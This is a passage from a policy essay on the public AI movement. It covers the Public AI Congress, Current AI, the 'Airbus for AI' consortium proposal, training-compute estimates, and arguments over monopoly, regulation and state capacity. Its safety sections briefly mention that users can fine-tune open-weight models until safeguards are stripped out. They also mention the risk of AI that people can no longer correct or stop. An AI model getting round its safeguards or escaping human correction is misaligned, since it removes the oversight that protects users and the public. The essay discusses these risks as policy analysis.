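On 11 February the Network held a 90-minute Public AI Congress, an official side event of the summit. *Public AI Congress* (2025) lists Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House as chair and speakers from AI Sweden, the ETH AI Center in Zurich and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Joshua Tan and Brandon Jackson spoke for Metagov. The Utility's team later named Swedish, Swiss and Spanish projects among those it supports, so the Congress may have helped it find partners. However, the meeting was for people building public AI, and governments made no commitments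 there.

Current AI, the much richer partnership founded at the same summit, has no known formal link to the Network, though one of its backers, the McGovern foundation, also helped pay for Aspen Digital's work with the Network. Current AI's other backers include the French government, the MacArthur and Ford foundations, Google and Salesforce. Together, the backers initially committed $400 million towards its $2.5 billion target.

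Current AI's first grants totaled $3.2 million, less than 1% of the initial commitments. In 2026 it released Alpha Chat, a chatbot that uses the Swiss model Apertus, so the public can now use Apertus through two nonprofit chat services. Having two services helps if one closes, but it also divides a small audience and duplicates some of the work. Current AI's backers include technology companies, so to meet the Network's test of public control, it would also have to show that its funders cannot steer it.

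### An Airbus for AI

The campaign's most ambitious proposal appeared in August 2025, a month before the Utility opened. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson et al., 2025) argues that middle powers should combine their national AI projects into one company. Middle powers are countries such as Canada, Japan and Switzerland, which have AI capacity but cannot match the US or China alone. Tan and Jackson wrote the paper with Robin Berjon, a researcher also affiliated with Metagov, and Diane Coyle. The Network has not adopted the proposal.

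The paper supports public AI, but it says that giving national laboratories some of the world's most powerful supercomputers has produced "publicly-funded models that are not actually being used". It lists Sweden's GPT-SW3, Singapore's SEA-LION and Spain's Salamandra among the models these laboratories have built. The laboratories can do research, but they lack risk capital and people who know how to develop and sell a product. They are also cautious about legal risks such as copyright.

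Supporting a private national champion has not solved the problem either. According to figures cited by Tan and colleagues, ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while the French company Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% even in France. A successful champion may also be sold abroad, as Finland's Silo AI was when the American chipmaker AMD bought it after it had used publicly funded supercomputers.

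Airbus is the precedent because European governments faced a similar problem in the late 1960s. Their national aircraft makers were too small to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, so France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, pooled money, divided the work and committed in advance to the market. Britain made wings, for example, and Spain made tail sections.

The proposed Public AI Company would divide its work between a shared centre and national members. The centre would train the basic models, pool computing power and expertise, and run a single product and brand. Each member would adapt the models to its own languages and culture, run them in local data centres and deal with the local public. The proposal compares these members to national airlines, which fly aircraft built by a larger group. A member could be a public laboratory, such as Japan's RIKEN, or a private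 company, such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere.

This mixture makes the proposal more practical but weakens the claim to public control. The paper calls for managers to make commercial decisions "based on customer needs, not political favor". A company needs that freedom to compete, yet the Network's definition gives the public ultimate control even when the public's wishes are commercially inconvenient. The paper suggests public stakes and a utility model for the national members, but does not specify who would have the final say if managers and the public disagreed.

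In the first step, ten people would work for three months with about 100,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $150,000. They would build on existing open models and test whether anyone wanted the product. That much computing time is about 1% of what was needed to train the larger Apertus model, but it is enough to run a modest service. The Utility had slightly more in its first month and launched with a new public model, as the paper had recommended. It looks very much like a trial of the idea, although it has not yet produced the joint company.

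Tan and colleagues concede that such a company could fail. Governments might favour their national firms, as happened with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that suffered from infighting. A complicated public-private structure might slow everyone down, and badly designed subsidies could crowd out private firms or keep a weak company alive. Political support might also fade, a problem that delayed the ITER fusion project. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a few laboratories, avoiding permanent national quotas and agreeing in advance how to close the company if it fails.

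Another difficulty is that AI models are replaced much faster than aircraft. An airliner can stay on sale for decades, so a consortium has time to negotiate and recover its costs. Apertus roughly matched Llama 3 only after Meta had replaced Llama 3. A Public AI Company would need to agree on a new model every year or so, while several governments watched how it divided the work.

### Would pooled computing power close the gap?

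A common rule estimates the computation needed to train a model as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve the parameters. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. That is at most about 16 times as many as Apertus took.

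Several countries together could afford this. Sixteen times the Apertus run is about 140 million GPU-hours, which would cost between $210 million and $340 million at the prices quoted for the Utility. Current AI's initial commitments would cover it. The job would take three months on about 65,000 GPUs of the type used for Apertus. A single European gigafactory is supposed to have more chips than that. Sixteen smaller centres in different countries would be a poor substitute, because chips training one model have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections.

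Buying the computing time alone would not produce a model as good as Claude. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which frontier labs largely keep to themselves. The original Apertus, the Swiss model, trailed open-weight models of similar size, which also suggests that methods and data matter. Some of those models probably trained on more text, so the gap can't be attributed to methods alone. But a consortium that repeated the Swiss approach at 16 times the scale would probably still fall short of Claude.

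Hardware remains important for the work before the final training run. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need a lot of it to find out which methods work. The Swiss team had little to spare, because its main run probably used most of its allocation.

Governments that wanted a competitive public lab would therefore have to pay for years of experiments and for the people to run them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that middle powers struggle to match frontier labs' pay. Their plan would pool expertise as well as machines, and members could offer access to public datasets that private rivals lack. Sharing expertise and data would address the gap with frontier labs more directly than a larger supercomputer would. A separate objection is that another frontier lab could speed up a dangerous race.

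## The argument against relying on private labs, and the objections to it

The campaign's requests to governments rest on an argument about what happens when a few companies supply something that everyone needs. The Network's white paper makes it in pieces, which fit together like this:

1. AI is becoming essential infrastructure.
2. Private suppliers of such infrastructure tend to become monopolies, lock their customers in and later enclose what people had come to share.
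3. Regulation can slow these firms down but cannot set their direction.
4. Public bodies can provide AI that is open to everyone, answers to the public and lasts.

The campaign concludes that governments should pay for public AI alongside the private labs. Nobody in the campaign proposes closing those labs, so an opponent only needs to show that the public money would achieve little. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) adds a step about open models to the argument and answers five opposing views.

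### Essential infrastructure

The Network expects AI to enter nearly every workplace and transaction, so a price rise or an outage at one supplier would affect everyone who had built on it. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of companies that process medical text. If they all rely on one model, its owner can disrupt the whole industry by changing a policy. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) applies the same concern to countries. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, and warns that a supplier state could restrict service or hold back its best models.

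This forecast is fairly safe, but it does not establish a need for public provision. Food is essential, and private firms supply most of it. The need for public provision depends on whether buyers can switch suppliers. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) objects that a public utility serves customers in one place, while AI suppliers compete across the world. Lockwood works in the AI infrastructure business and used to work in government supercomputing. The critique responds to *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), which calls for the US government to own and run parts of the AI supply chain. Lockwood does not discuss the Network, but several of the points apply to it.

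### Monopoly, lock-in and enclosure

The Network bases this premise on the history of other industries. Apple used its control of both the phone and the app store to take 30% of sales. Twitter and Reddit offered nearly free access while users built communities there, then tightened control once investors wanted a return. AI firms are now giving services away while spending tens of billions to compete with each other, and the Network expects them to exploit their control in similar ways later.

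Tan and colleagues add an economic explanation in *Airbus for AI*. Training a model costs a great deal up front, while each further answer costs almost nothing, so the firm with the most customers can spread the cost of training most widely. Economists call the extreme case a natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. This explanation is in tension with the argument about open models, which Tan also helped to write and which depends on inference being expensive. They can both be partly true, since tiny costs add up over billions of answers. But the more of a firm's spending goes on inference, the less it gains from spreading the cost of training.

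Defenders of the market reply that it is working. OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek offer advanced models cheaply or free. Lockwood asks how anyone can see "little competition" when companies are racing so fiercely in an industry that had no clear path to profit. Tan and colleagues answer that "access is not governance", because a company can withdraw that access at any time. They largely concede the point about price and argue about control instead.

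The evidence from 2026 mostly favours the defenders on competition between models. Even the Swiss supercomputing centre offers rival open-weight models alongside Apertus. Training costs also look lower than the campaign assumed. *Airbus for AI* cites a forecast that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027, whereas Kaplan's ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models implies less than about $340 million at the Utility's prices. A newcomer would still need much more than that, because it would also have to pay for research and failed experiments. Consumer use was far more concentrated in 2025, when ChatGPT dominated the chatbot market. Low prices don't show whether competition is healthy, because a costly fight for future dominance would also produce them.

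### What downloadable weights are worth

Supporters of open-source AI would counter monopoly by publishing the models. Tan and colleagues reply that weights alone are "inert", because somebody still has to pay for machines, train the raw model to be a helpful assistant, connect it to tools and keep it running. Companies often keep that later work secret even when they publish the weights. Developers also lose the feedback that would improve the next version, because each host keeps its own users' questions. The paper compares this to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so vast that readers must hire a guide.

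"Inert" is too strong a word for small models. The smaller Apertus runs on ordinary processors, and even a local news site hosts its own copy of Apertus. The argument applies better to the largest models and to people without technical help.

One opposing view is that open models will catch up in time. Tan and colleagues point out that the strongest open models come from rich companies, which could stop publishing them. In May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million monthly downloads, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, and 29,000 for Ai2's OLMo 2 7B. Singapore's SEA-LION project supports both sides. Sanders and Schneier report on Schneier on Security that its team trained its early models from scratch but now largely adapts models from Google and Alibaba. The companies' models were good enough to replace a public one, but the project now depends on firms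 that do not disclose their training data. The team plans to base a coming version on Apertus.

Another objection is that commercial hosting already works, since companies such as Hugging Face and Replicate run open models at affordable prices. Tan and colleagues answer that hosts can change their terms and that Meta's licence lets it revoke permission. This is their weakest reply. Several hosts can run the same weights, so customers can leave one that raises its prices, and Apertus's licence doesn't have that problem. The Utility itself uses commercial hosts. The case for the Utility is stronger for people those hosts have little reason to serve, such as users who cannot pay. Tan and colleagues also admit that Meta and other companies would gain from publicly funded inference, so a government would have to watch whom it was subsidising.

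### Regulation as the alternative

One objection is that governments could regulate private labs instead of building AI themselves. The Network answers that regulation lets a society slow AI development but not direct it, and that firms often leave regulated markets. Tan and colleagues add that a law can curb harmful behaviour without giving anyone a usable service. Vincent and colleagues argue that officials who have built AI will know better how to regulate it.

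But regulation can steer AI development. To comply with the EU's AI Act, the developers of Apertus, a public model, removed more than 2.5 million documents from its training data because their owners had opted out. Regulation also affects all the customers of every firm it covers, while a public service affects only its own users and any rivals that feel pressure to compete with it. Lockwood makes this argument about privacy, saying that if strict rules are right for public AI, governments should apply them to everyone.

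Much of the movement does not want to choose between regulating private labs and building public AI. *Policy 101*, a Harvard primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, counts utility-style regulation of private firms as part of public AI. The two approaches compete mainly for money and political attention. Regulation has the better claim to these where the aim is to prevent harm, and public provision has the better claim where the market ignores people.

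### Whether public bodies can deliver

Lockwood's main objection is that the US government would struggle to hire and keep leading specialists. It would have to pay them more than the president, and many would still leave because decisions that need consensus are slow. A public data centre could also stand idle for weeks when Congress fails to pass a budget. Lockwood wanted to see a leading government supercomputer train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of running a few steps and publishing a paper. Lockwood praises the US energy department and science foundation for building supercomputers through contractors, but thinks a fully government-owned system would waste that experience.

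Tan and colleagues call the worry about slow, easily captured institutions "a valid concern". They cite GPS, the internet, the Hubble telescope and CERN as public successes, and add that governments can fund nonprofits instead of doing the work themselves. However, those projects did not have to win customers from established companies. Lockwood argues that the US government innovates best where there is no commercial interest, and chatbots attract a lot of it.

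Apertus is better evidence that a public team can do the work. About 20 research staff concentrated on it for six months, with some 80 others contributing, and they finished a model a fourteenth of the size that Lockwood had asked for. Quality is harder to achieve, and Vincent and colleagues say that public AI must be competitive or "risk irrelevance". Sanders and Schneier compare the original Apertus to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT's 2022 release. They still think users might prefer its answers to GPT-5's a third of the time, because people favour a model with a 20% higher test score in only 67% of cases. That does not follow, because the 67%, as they describe it, counts pairs of models rather than individual answers, and the less popular model in a pair may lose nearly every time.

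The Swiss team also worked quickly partly because it kept politicians out. Sanders and Schneier write that the scientists did not want to answer to political bodies. The developers surveyed about 140 Swiss residents on the model's charter and found 97% average agreement, but the survey gave residents no power to change it. Independence protects the project from political capture but weakens the public control promised in the fourth premise. Permanence poses a similar problem, because the Utility's team has said it will explore advertising, which would give it some of the incentives that the Network distrusts in private firms.

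### What the campaign says about safety

The Network treats safety mainly as a matter of incentives. It argues in its white paper that private firms cut corners as they race, while public builders could develop safer practices for others to adopt or for governments to require. It also warns that firms short of money may cut safety work first, as some did with their AI ethics teams. The harms named in the paper include misinformation, biased automated decisions and unemployment. The paper does not discuss loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or catastrophic misuse, such as help with making a biological weapon.

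Lockwood disputes that the industry is reckless, noting that worried employees left AI companies and founded safer ones with private money. But those companies then had to compete in the same race, so their existence is weak evidence that the market has solved the problem. The Network's alternative also needs more evidence. So far, the clearest example of a public developer setting a higher standard is Apertus's respect for website owners' opt-outs, which has little to do with dangerous capabilities.

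In a related paper, Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that capable models could help people create dangerous substances or find weaknesses in computer systems. They would rather govern how developers build a model than monitor how people use it, and they accept that full transparency can conflict with safety. *Airbus for AI* suggests independent audits for misuse risk, funded by a small charge on a public utility's revenue. Neither paper specifies which findings should stop a release.

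### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and users can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes a project on open-weight models in general by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The project's summary says that open models could spread power more widely but that users can easily strip out the safeguards, so the center planned to commission research on safeguards that resist tampering.

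The objection is that the permanence the Network values is also a hazard, because the copies that prevent a company from taking a model private also prevent anyone from recalling it. For Apertus the added danger is probably small, since anyone planning harm can download a more capable model. It is smaller still for the Utility, which can filter requests and close accounts. The objection would apply fully to a Public AI Company that reached the frontier and published its weights. *Airbus for AI* doesn't settle whether the company should publish them, suggesting that regulators tie new investment to either open releases or independent audits. Keeping dangerous weights private would be safer, but outsiders would then have to trust the auditors.

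### Another competitor in the race

A new frontier lab would increase competition among labs and leave all of them less time for testing. This general worry about AI development underlies campaigns to slow the whole field, such as the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause organised by the Future of Life Institute. Some people in the public AI movement share it. Sanders and Schneier blame a "manufactured 'arms race'" for many of the industry's harms and want public developers to work at a useful scale instead of chasing superintelligence. Their position is hard to reconcile with a proposal for a public lab at the frontier.

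Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, endorsed the pause letter and also co-wrote the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which urges mid-sized economies to reach the frontier together and perhaps surpass it. Its reply to the race objection would be that countries that stay out must either depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind by avoiding them. The blueprint also argues that industries want AI they can control and rely on, so a newcomer could compete on reliability.

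The new lab might push its rivals towards safety if customers do reward reliability. But a lab that must stay at the frontier has to move as fast as its rivals, and fear of national weakness already drives the existing race. The reply would be more convincing if the members agreed in advance to fall behind whenever their safety tests required it. This objection doesn't apply to the Utility, which runs models that others have already published.

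### Abuse by the state

The Future of Life Institute fears both corporate monopolies and governments that use AI for surveillance and propaganda. Longview Philanthropy's *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, a call for funding proposals, lists oversight of government AI and protection against mass surveillance among its priorities. Neither organisation is attacking public AI, and Longview's priorities also include building computing power in democracies. Lockwood is more combative, calling it "patently absurd" to claim that government AI would be free of conflicts of interest. In passages Lockwood quotes, Sitaraman and Pascal admit that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

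This danger would be greatest at a state-backed frontier lab, whose government owners could use the most capable systems against their own citizens. It is milder with the Utility, because a nonprofit runs it and its users can use the same models elsewhere. But the Utility stores conversations, and a government that funded it could ask to see them or try to slant the national system prompt. Foreign users may be especially wary. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, argues that many customers prefer a provider whose government they trust and want assurance that it will not cut them off. On this view, public ownership could push more of them towards domestic services.

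*Airbus for AI* replies that a consortium can reach the necessary scale without concentrating power in one country, and counts this as a gain for safety. Because several governments would share the central lab, any one of them would find it harder to misuse the lab unnoticed. The protection is only partial, because each national member would run its own adapted model, and each extra copy of a dangerous model is one more that a government could abuse or a thief could steal.

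### Why the Future of Life Institute funded this work

The Future of Life Institute is mainly interested in who controls advanced AI. In July 2024 it gave Joshua Tan $15,000 to design a network of publicly funded labs for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking (Future of Life Institute, 2024). According to a summary reproduced by Granted AI, Tan argued for several safe AGIs under a multilateral institution, developing an earlier proposal by Bengio. Other grants in the same round went to rival designs, including a single global agency and a treaty banning misaligned AGI, so the institute was exploring options more than endorsing Tan's. Tan also credits an institute grant with supporting the work on *Airbus for AI*.

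A separate programme, worth up to $4 million, invited proposals on "public AI" as a possible remedy for concentrated power. The Future of Life Institute describes three outcomes it wants to avoid: tyranny by governments, domination by corporations, and AI that no human controls. Public labs appeal to it as a way to escape corporate control without giving all control to one state. It still regards spreading control without also spreading high-risk systems as an unsolved problem.

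The institute also considers open source insufficient and told applicants that it would probably not fund projects that equate democratisation with making AI widely available. By that standard, the Utility, which the institute has also funded, is only a beginning, because it has done much more to widen access than to give the public control.
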